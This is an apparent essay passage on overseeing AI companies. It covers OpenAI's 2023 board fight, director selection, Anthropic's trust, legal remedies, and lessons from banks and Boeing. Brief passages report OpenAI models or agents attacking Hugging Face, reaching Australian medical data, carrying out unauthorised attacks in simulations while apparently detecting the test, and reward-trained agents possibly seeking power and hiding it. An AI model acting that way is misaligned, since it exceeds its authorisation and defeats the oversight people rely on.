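One of two common explanations for the board's defeat is that the directors had a workable plan available but carried out a bad one. Nadella called their handling of Altman's dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever still defends his reasons for wanting Altman removed, but he blamed haste, inexperience and "legal advice that wasn't very good".

The other explanation is that no amount of skill would have been enough, because the people who could make OpenAI work did not answer to the board. The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described the nonprofit's safeguards as "unable to withstand the unfettered force of raw money power".

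| | Poor execution | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Why staff rebelled | The board gave them little reason to trust its decision | Their shares and jobs depended on reversing it |
| Why Microsoft backed Altman | The board surprised it and would not explain | It had billions of dollars and its own products at risk |
| Why no successor held on | The board had not secured anyone's commitment | No successor could have protected the shares and the computing supply |
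| What would have changed the result | Evidence, a willing successor and earlier calls to investors | Less staff equity and more than one supplier |

The staff letter supports the first explanation, because its signatories objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". But employees worried about their shares would probably have complained about the process too, since it makes a better public argument than their finances would.

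Murati's case suggests that a fuller explanation might not have been enough. She texted Altman on the Sunday night that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and she kept trying to bring him back. But she already knew most of the reasons and had never thought they justified dismissal. Employees who knew nothing about them might have reacted differently.

Microsoft's motives were also mixed. Nadella testified that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees" because he feared the employees would leave en masse. If stability was his main aim, he might have supported a well-prepared successor. According to GeekWire, he also described the partnership as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. The two companies depended on each other, and the board might have been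 able to use that if it had approached Microsoft early. By the Sunday, though, Altman was telling Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a compromise D'Angelo was working on. He also wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

Better evidence could separate the explanations:

- **Who signed, and when.** If employees with few shares signed as readily and as early as those with many, money was probably not the main reason. If signatures rose sharply after Microsoft's offer or the suspension of the share sale, structure mattered more.
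- **What explanation achieved.** Some managers presumably learned more than others about the board's reasons. If the better-informed were less likely to sign, a fuller public statement might have helped.
- **What Microsoft discussed on the first day.** Messages showing that it would have accepted another chief executive would favour poor execution. Messages showing that it ruled this out at once would favour structure.
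- **Other companies.** A carefully prepared dismissal at a company with similar staff shareholdings and a similar dependence on one supplier would be the most direct comparison, though there are few such companies.

Both explanations seem partly right on the available evidence. The structure allowed staff and Microsoft to defeat the board, and the directors' poor execution gave them little reason to hold back. The two are hard to separate because a competent board plans around its structural weaknesses. If the directors had waited until the share sale closed, for example, employees would already have been paid and would have had less to lose by accepting a new chief executive.

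The directors did not prepare more openly because they feared that Altman would defeat them if he found out. Suppose they had consulted Nadella, one other investor and a possible successor, with a 10% chance of a leak from each. The chance of at least one leak would be 27%. If a leak leaves the board with an outcome worth 50, and successful preparation raises the chance that staff stay to 85%, consulting all three is worth about 64 on average. Keeping the executive is worth 60, and a secret dismissal with only a 20% chance that staff stay is worth 24. Secrecy looks better only if the directors expect little reaction, as they mistakenly did.

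### Whether the threat is now empty

OpenAI's board may be unable to credibly threaten its chief executive with dismissal again. Altman has survived one dismissal, and three of the four directors who voted for it lost their seats. Employees and investors learned that they could reverse such a decision within a week, and some of them now have far more to protect. WIRED reported that Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion in May 2026. OpenAI no longer relies on Microsoft alone for computing power, but it owes enormous sums to several suppliers, and a leadership crisis could frighten the investors expected to fund those payments.

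In 2023 the board asked people to accept its judgement of Altman's character, but gave them only one sentence of explanation and no examples. Suppose instead that the safety committee orders a halt in writing, the chief executive releases the model anyway, and the model helps someone attack a hospital. Employees could check that the order came before the release, and some of them would probably have opposed the launch. Their shares would also no longer give them a clear reason to support the executive, because lawsuits and lost customers could cost them more than a change of leadership.

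A breach like this might reduce the value to the mission of keeping the executive from 60 to 40. If nothing else changed, the board would need a 43% chance that the staff would stay to justify dismissal, down from 71%. If a successor was also ready to rebuild the company after an exodus, so that the worst outcome was worth 30 instead of 10, a 20% chance would be enough. The board could then go ahead even if an investor offered everyone a job.

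Directors can do much of the preparation without alarming the chief executive. Most large companies keep a succession plan in case the chief executive falls ill, and directors can ask the person named in it whether they would really serve. They can learn the dates of share sales from the company's ordinary business. When they are ready to act, they can hear the executive's reply during leave and publish examples along with the decision. The 2023 board took almost none of these steps, though they don't guarantee success.

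The board's milder powers and the threat of dismissal depend on each other. Written rules and vetoes also help the board prepare for a dismissal, because if the chief executive violates them, the board can prove a breach.

A better-prepared board could therefore credibly threaten to dismiss a chief executive who openly defied it. The threat would be much weaker against the omissions and misleading assurances that OpenAI's directors complained of in 2023, because such conduct seldom produces a single breach that outsiders can quickly understand. An executive who wanted to escape restraint would do better to keep the directors poorly informed than to disobey them. If the public evidence comes from an accident, the board may succeed in removing the chief executive only after the harm it was supposed to prevent has occurred.

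## Who chooses the directors and who can hold them to their duty

Directors will prepare to dismiss a chief executive only if they think they might one day want to. If the executive helps choose new directors, the board can have fewer such directors after each vacancy is filled, without anyone breaking a rule. Someone outside the board may then have to hold the directors to their duty.

### Why success makes a board less independent

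In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) try to explain how a board can supervise a chief executive who helps to choose its members. They treat each vacancy as a negotiation, open or unspoken, between the directors and the executive. The executive wants a new director who will not supervise too closely, and the directors want to keep a good executive. How much the directors concede depends on how able they think the executive is compared with possible replacements.

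Suppose the executive is either good, and worth 10 more to the company than the best available successor, or bad, and worth 10 less. The directors start 60% confident that the executive is good, and after several successful years they are 90% confident.

| | 60% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's average advantage over a successor | 2 | 8 |
| Gain from finding out whether the executive is good | 4 | 1 |

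At 90% confidence, the advantage of keeping the executive is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Checking helps only if it leads the board to replace a bad executive, which saves 0.1 × 10 = 1. A successful executive can therefore ask for four times as much as before, in pay or in friendly directors, when checking is worth only a quarter as much. Directors who agree aren't necessarily weak, because they are keeping someone valuable by giving up scrutiny they think they hardly need. After a run of bad results, the executive has less bargaining power and checking is worth more, so the board can insist on more independent colleagues.

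Hermalin and Weisbach (2001) surveyed the research in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* and concluded that boards seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. They found no relation between a board's composition and the company's performance, but did find one between its composition and its decisions about replacing the chief executive. Independent directors may therefore do little for profits but still matter a good deal when a board considers dismissing the chief executive.

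A safety-focused board has an extra problem because the successes its directors can see are mostly commercial. ChatGPT's popularity is good evidence that Altman can build a business, but hardly any evidence about whether he tells the board what it needs to know. If directors trust him to keep them informed because he has built a successful business, the board will lose its independence for reasons unrelated to its mission.

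### OpenAI's directors since 2023

The model fits November 2023 well. The staff revolt showed that the board had no successor who could keep the company together. This gave Altman about as much bargaining power as an executive can have, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

Researchers sometimes measure an executive's influence over a board by the share of directors who joined after the executive took office. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and when the board dismissed him, Toner was the only director who had joined since then. By the end of 2025, D'Angelo was the only director besides Altman who had joined before 2019. But Toner voted to dismiss Altman, so the measure shows how many chances an executive has had to influence appointments, not whether the directors were loyal.

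OpenAI has also made appointments that look more independent. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), sits on the nonprofit foundation's board but not on the company's, according to SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. He may observe the company's board meetings, so he gets information without sharing responsibility for revenue. But the company's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so Kolter has no vote on dismissal, the strongest sanction.

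Kolter has a vote on the foundation's board, which could replace the company's directors. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors sit outside the company's board, most likely Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. To reach a majority of six, they would need four votes from people who sit on both boards and would be judging themselves or their colleagues.

In May 2026 Kolter testified that it had "not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety", KTVU reported. His experience may reflect the whole company or only the part that management showed him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a persistent critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press, whose article SecurityWeek republished, that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Almost a year later there was still no public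 evidence that the committee had any staff.

#### Christiano's estimate

Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. When he joined the foundation's board and the SSC, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). These figures imply that the yearly risk grows, because if the first year passes without such a loss, the risk over the next two is about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year.

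He expects that companies may soon fully automate AI research, which could speed up progress enough to produce superintelligent systems. Developers currently train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer just theoretical. He called his percentages subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable.

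Few directors publish such a figure about their own company's industry. If he later approves a model that greatly speeds up AI research, outsiders can ask what has lowered his estimate. He can also read a report on a model's dangers without management interpreting it for him, so the committee is more likely to know when to object. But he is only one member of a committee that decides together, and executives may be more guarded with him if they expect him to want to stop them.

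The timing fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, since he joined two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also had to reassure senators and regulators, and having a respected pessimist on the board helps with that. His statement appeared six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so he probably had no part in the decision to release it. A better test will be whether the committee ever delays a model that management wants to sell, and whether OpenAI discloses the delay.

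### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to address the problem of who selects directors by giving some of that power to a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company. When the trust was set up in 2023, Anthropic's board had five members and the trust could elect one, a number due to rise to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board later grew to seven. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority.

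The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, resigned in May. loops noted that his seat was still empty in October. By then the trust had elected four directors, three of whom remained: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

#### Who the trustees are

In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacancy:

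- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October.

The prospectus says the trust has expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looked like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". This may matter less than it seems, because the trustees' main job is to pick directors, not to assess models. But they have to recognise which candidates could assess a model, and Christiano, who could have helped with that, left the trust long ago.

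Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had been appointed to the trust. It wrote then that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic". In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he did anything improper as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and one who might work there next year could have a strong reason to stay on good terms with its founders. Requiring trustees to wait two years after leaving the trust before taking a job at Anthropic would remove most of the doubt about their independence.

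#### The seventh director

Accounts of the trust usually give it four of the seven board seats, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, did in October. Days before Anthropic sold its shares, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust elects only three directors by itself. It nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders are likely to control that committee.

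So neither side can choose a majority alone. Suppose the trust's three directors want to dismiss Amodei, who does not vote, and the two other directors elected by the founders and ordinary shareholders oppose it. The trust's side leads three to two but needs four of the six votes for a majority, so the director whom both sides had to accept decides the outcome. The trust is therefore less able to dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes than four seats would suggest.

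Nasdaq, the exchange that lists Anthropic, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's powers. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but as a side effect it has given the chief executive's sister a say over the deciding vote.

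#### How shareholders can change the trust

The trust's designers let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe in case the trustees went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical essay, pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed the size of that supermajority. Investors could easily abolish the trust if the threshold were 60%, but it would be nearly permanent at 95%. loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate as it stood before the share sale, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was also unpublished.

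Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders, whose special share gives them a majority of the general vote, can overrule the trust if the employees join them. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff could apparently help defeat theirs by voting.

The founders' control has limits. Lichtenberg reported that their share of the vote follows the public's votes if most of them cannot agree on how to vote, and disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust should grow stronger as the founders leave. Once the founders' share disappears, the board would also move to staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. It would then take longer for a hostile buyer to replace the directors, or for the trust to replace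 directors it had chosen badly.

Even a strong trust would act slowly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and the company must warn them of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But if their directors approve a dangerous release, the trustees' main remedy is to choose different directors, and the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority."

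It is also unclear who could act against trustees who neglected their duty. The essay on the trust's possible powerlessness quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. The trust is supposed to balance the influence of these same parties, and the public, whom it exists to benefit, apparently cannot enforce the agreement.

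### Attorneys general

OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so a state attorney general can act on the public's behalf to demand its records, sue its directors for breach of duty and ask a court to remove them. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware add specific promises, including that its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

Specific promises make a case much easier to prove. If the SSC ordered a halt and management released the model anyway, the state could point to the order and the release date as evidence that the agreements had been breached. Under general charity law, it might have to persuade a judge that the release betrayed a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, while experts argued over how dangerous the model was.

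The state can protect the committee's authority in this way, but it cannot ensure that the committee uses good judgement. If the SSC hears about a dangerous model and raises no objection, OpenAI has probably kept its promise. An attorney general would then have to show that the directors had neglected their duties, which is much harder than proving a broken promise. The attorney general would first have to learn what the committee knew, and state lawyers cannot follow every training run. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor with other priorities may not ask many questions.

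OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy cited this supervision in her closing argument in Musk's lawsuit, telling the jury that the foundation answered to "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general", according to KTVU. Anthropic has no equivalent supervision because it is not a charity. Its certificate of incorporation includes the purpose of benefiting humanity, but those who can sue to enforce that purpose are mainly its stockholders.

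### Shareholders and the oversight duty

Stockholders can sue directors who fail to watch over a company. In the Caremark case of 1996, they sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware court approved a modest settlement, but the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that brings serious problems to them. Later decisions made this part of the duty of loyalty. Directors breach that duty if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

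For years, claims that directors had neglected their duty of oversight nearly always failed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them somewhat more credible. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder obtained the board's records and alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results that apparently never reached the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead, reasoning that a company that makes only ice cream has to monitor whether its product is safe to eat. The parties later settled for $60 million. A similar claim against Boeing's directors survived an early challenge in 2021.

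An AI developer's models are as central to its business as ice cream was to Blue Bell's. A board with no committee, no schedule and no reports on dangerous capabilities would risk a lawsuit. OpenAI has the SSC, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. The duty gives directors a good legal reason to insist on information, even if the request offends an executive.

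Once a committee exists, though, a stockholder will find it hard to win. There are four main obstacles:

- **Bad faith.** The stockholder must show that the directors knowingly failed in their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and a committee that meets, reads its reports and reaches a poor decision has normally met the standard.
- **Permission to sue.** The claim belongs to the company, so the board would ordinarily decide whether to bring it. The stockholder first has to convince a court that the directors could not judge the matter fairly, usually without having questioned any of them.
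- **Business risk.** Most successful claims involve broken laws. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the court refused to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. If no law forbids the release of a dangerous model, directors can argue that they misjudged a risk too.
- **Whose loss counts.** Any damages go to the company for its own losses. If a model helped to kill thousands of strangers, the deaths would matter in this kind of suit only to the extent that they cost the company money.

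Delaware also lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. They need to hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, so someone with about a millionth of the company could sue. Winning would be harder, because the law protects directors if their balancing decision was informed, free of conflicts and one that some sensible person could have made.

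In practice, a public benefit corporation does more to protect cautious directors than to punish reckless ones. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors could not easily have refused Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused it. He also expects a stock-market listing to help informally, because investors will ask questions and a company that wants their trust will have to answer. They may ask mostly about revenue, but a listed company that misleads them about safety also risks a securities fraud suit, which does not require proof that the directors failed to supervise.

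### Donors and rivals

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, sued it after starting a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping. About $150 billion in damages was at stake.

A nine-person jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The German broadcaster DW reported that the verdict was unanimous. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and ruled that the claims "are dismissed as untimely", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk has said he will appeal.

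OpenAI won the case without any finding that its directors had been faithful to the mission. The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had betrayed it. It also did not reach the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

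Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a mission erodes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit business in 2019, took Microsoft's money in stages and reorganised in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may be unable to show harm, but waiting until the harm is obvious may mean missing the deadline. Attorneys general have longer, and California's has ten years to bring such a claim. A rival who sues also has motives that are easy to attack. OpenAI argued throughout Musk's lawsuit that he wanted to hurt a competitor, and he may well have, even if some of his complaints were sound.

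The suit was more useful as a source of information. It put directors and executives under oath, and without it the public would not know that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay. But no board can count on an aggrieved billionaire to sue, and the three weeks of testimony about 2023 came too late to help anyone supervise OpenAI that year.

### Employees who report dangers

Employees usually know about a danger long before regulators or stockholders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some of them since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists but does not have to be right.

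The law also requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for such reports and to share the reports, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. A chief executive therefore cannot lawfully withhold the reports from the whole board.

It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so product engineers and contractors may not qualify. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The directors most needed early warnings like the one McCauley got from an employee about the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. But that employee would probably have had no protection under this part of the law,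 because hardly anyone thought the test could cause a catastrophe.

It is safer for an employee to take a concern to the attorney general than to a journalist or a friend at another laboratory. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, citing their handling of sensitive information, and this probably made many of their colleagues think about whom they could safely tell. A quarterly report is too slow when a launch is days away, so a board still needs someone employees can telephone.

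### Whether a company should decide at all

Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments had to regulate AI, as they argued in The Economist in May 2024. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) quotes their central claim that "even with every advantage" arrangements like OpenAI's would not be enough. If a nonprofit board that investors could not remove was unable to hold a chief executive to account, boards with weaker powers are unlikely to do so.

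The board they sat on had unusual legal independence, but it did not have "every advantage", because it lacked a willing successor to the chief executive and its own sources of information. Its failure is good evidence that legal independence is not enough, but weaker evidence about how a properly prepared board would do.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the law firm WilmerHale had rejected the idea that safety concerns required replacing Altman. Their reply does not address Toner and McCauley's argument about whether directors can supervise an executive under commercial pressure. That argument could be right even if every product OpenAI released in 2023 was safe.

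Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but still argued for regulation, calling it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, so caution could lose OpenAI customers, and competitors that were further behind had even stronger reasons to take risks. He also pointed to OpenAI's record on disclosure, since its agents had gained access to Australian government medical data and it had apparently waited weeks to tell officials.

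Even an excellent board at OpenAI could stop only OpenAI's models, not Google's or Meta's, and the people at risk from all of these models have no vote on any of the three companies' boards. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a similar worry with Ortutay about whether competition, including from open Chinese models, would lead American companies to rethink their guardrails.

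#### What directors can do that regulators cannot

Directors can act faster than a regulator. A board can meet by telephone and order a halt the same evening, while a regulator generally needs legal grounds, evidence that will stand up in court and time to hear the company's side. Directors are also entitled to see plans, contracts and staff complaints that no regulator would know to ask for.

Directors probably know more about what the company intends, but a well-staffed public institute may know more about what its models do. The SSC's members are part-time, while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, employs professional model testers. Jackson cites the institute's finding that the released GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result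 harder to interpret. Even so, a director would learn more about Astra's behaviour from the institute's report than from most management briefings.

#### How a law can help a board

Regulation can lead a board to require stronger safeguards without replacing its judgement. In the earlier example of a release veto, the directors accepted safeguards at level 4 instead of 5 because they believed a careless rival was about to launch anyway. A law that also held the rival to level 5 would remove that reason. The directors would then require level 5 again, without gaining any new power over the executive.

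Laws also strengthen directors' existing duties. Courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk, but much less reluctant when directors ignore violations of the law. If a statute required tests before a dangerous model was used, a board that never asked about the tests would face a stronger claim that it had failed in its duty of oversight. A lone objecting director could then warn colleagues about their personal liability as well as appeal to their consciences.

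Directors may come to treat the legal minimum as all that anyone can ask of them, and a regulator's approval would give a chief executive a persuasive argument against further delay. That argument would be unsound wherever the law was out of date, which in AI could be most of the time. A board can guard against both problems by deciding in advance which of its own requirements go beyond the law.

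Christiano thinks that making the risk acceptable will take coordination within and between countries, but he joined OpenAI's board because developers can do a great deal on their own in the meantime, including slowing down. The remedy Jackson comes closest to proposing, a licence for public releases, would leave a large gap. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for release, so no one would have applied for a licence, and stopping it would still have been up to OpenAI's managers and directors.

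## What banks, aircraft makers, NASA and clinical trials show

Safety committees at AI companies are too new and too few to compare strong ones with weak ones, but other industries have tried for decades to restrain managers from inside the organization. Banks offer the best statistics, because there are many of them and they all went through the same crisis in 2007 and 2008. Boeing, NASA and drug trials offer fewer but more detailed cases.

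### Banks with powerful risk officers

Bank executives and traders can earn large bonuses from risks that pay off in most years and occasionally cause ruin. A chief risk officer is supposed to keep those risks within limits. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks where this officer had real standing lost less. They studied 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, and scored each one every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six facts:

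- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person ranked as an executive
- whether they were among the five best-paid
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The researchers measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical figure was 4.7%. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary difference between banks) had falls about 5% smaller the next year. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself in other years, the falls were about 13% smaller. The typical fall would then be 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%, a real but modest improvement. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and smaller share-price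 falls during it. The smaller falls seemed to owe more to the board committee's experience and activity than to the risk officer's pay.

But a cautious bank might both appoint a strong risk officer and take fewer risks, without the officer restraining anyone. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in culture, but not a change in attitude that affects both the appointment and the risk-taking. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used a source of variation that the bank had not chosen, which was how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. The result held, and they concluded that changing attitudes could not explain all of it. That seems about right, though a 1999 law that let banks into new businesses probably helped to drive the strengthening and could have changed their risks in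 other ways too.

Banks did not learn much from the 1998 Russian crisis. Those that suffered most had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the study most often cited in favour of giving risk officers direct access to the board. It has basic data on 372 American banks and details of reporting lines for 85 of them. Shares in those 85 banks lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. Other things being equal, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the rest, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse.

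The gap of about 50 points comes from only 13 banks, too few to make it a powerful argument for changing reporting lines at AI companies. The officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. Two or three unusual banks could have produced much of the difference. The researchers recorded the reporting lines in 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them. But the researchers could not rule out that cautious banks had chosen to have the officer report to the board.

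The same study found that banks with a risk committee did about 31 points worse than banks without one, while each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with a gain of about 5 points. At that rate, a committee would have had to meet six or seven times a year to close the gap, and the average was four. This arithmetic isn't a reliable measure of a committee's effect, since banks with more complicated risks were probably more likely to set one up, but it does suggest that an inactive committee is worth very little.

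Banks with more independent directors did no better in the financial crisis, and on some measures did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. Directors can be independent of the chief executive and still want what investors want.

### When the law required a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. This came close to an experiment. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and with banks slightly too small to be covered by the law.

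*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers' summary of their own study, reports no effect on risk from banks' new risk oversight functions. The researchers ran 120 versions of the test. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, roughly what chance alone would produce, and rose significantly in 14%. They had noted beforehand that a bank might take more risk once it trusted its new overseers. A safety-focused board should be concerned about that possibility even if shareholders might not be.

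A later paper, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, partly reconciles these results. It confirms that banks forced to adopt a committee became no safer, but finds lower risk at banks that had set one up voluntarily before the law, especially where its members had expertise in risk. This finding is mixed, because the voluntary adopters' worst days became milder but their everyday share-price swings grew. The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees, who described active monitoring, though they were not neutral judges of their own work. The chairs also admitted that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time.

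A committee may help only when the board wants it to, or the board's caution may produce the whole benefit and the committee may only be a sign of it. The bank data cannot separate these explanations. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has features of both groups, since the company's own board created it and two attorneys general later secured its powers. If the bank results carry over, that legal protection can preserve the committee without making it effective.

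### Boeing's safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's stockholders sued the directors for neglecting their oversight duty, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a note by the law firm Debevoise, recounts that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it.

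The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and required it to reform how its board oversaw safety. The company created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, separated the jobs of chair and chief executive, and promised that at least three directors would know about aviation, engineering or product safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, about every six weeks.

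On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. The aircraft landed safely and eight people had minor injuries, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. Federal investigators found that factory workers had opened the panel so others could repair rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody inspected the closed panel because there was no record that it had been opened.

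Boeing added a committee and also changed the information its directors received, as the ruling in the stockholders' second lawsuit shows. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) described "copious reporting" to the directors on manufacturing risks. They were supposed to hear of a significant safety incident within 24 hours if possible. They received figures on debris left in aircraft, lost tools and loose parts, and warnings about poor manufacturing records. In June 2023 they learned that repairs to earlier defects had risen by 2.4% since 2022. They also heard regularly about defects at Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that made about 70% of each 737 MAX, and approved a $100 million investment to help it.

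The directors therefore knew much more than their predecessors had in 2018. They knew that Boeing was doing a lot of repair work and that its records were sometimes poor, but not the crucial fact that a job done during repairs to one aircraft had gone unrecorded. A report compiled from Boeing's records could not include that job. To find it, someone would have had to compare finished aircraft with their paperwork. An AI company could do the equivalent by comparing the logs of what its chips had run with the list of approved uses of each model, which could reveal a test that nobody had mentioned.

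In December 2023 the safety committee learned that employees had made fewer reports through Boeing's internal channel for safety concerns than in 2022. The drop could mean that the factories were safer or that employees who had concerns had become more reluctant to report them.

The stockholders argued that so many reports of trouble amounted to a warning that the directors had ignored. Zurn dismissed the case, agreeing with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that quotes the ruling. This makes sense as law, because otherwise directors could protect themselves by asking for fewer reports. In practice, though, directors who receive dozens of moderate warnings at every meeting have little way of knowing which one should stop production, unless they have decided beforehand how serious a warning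 must be to do so.

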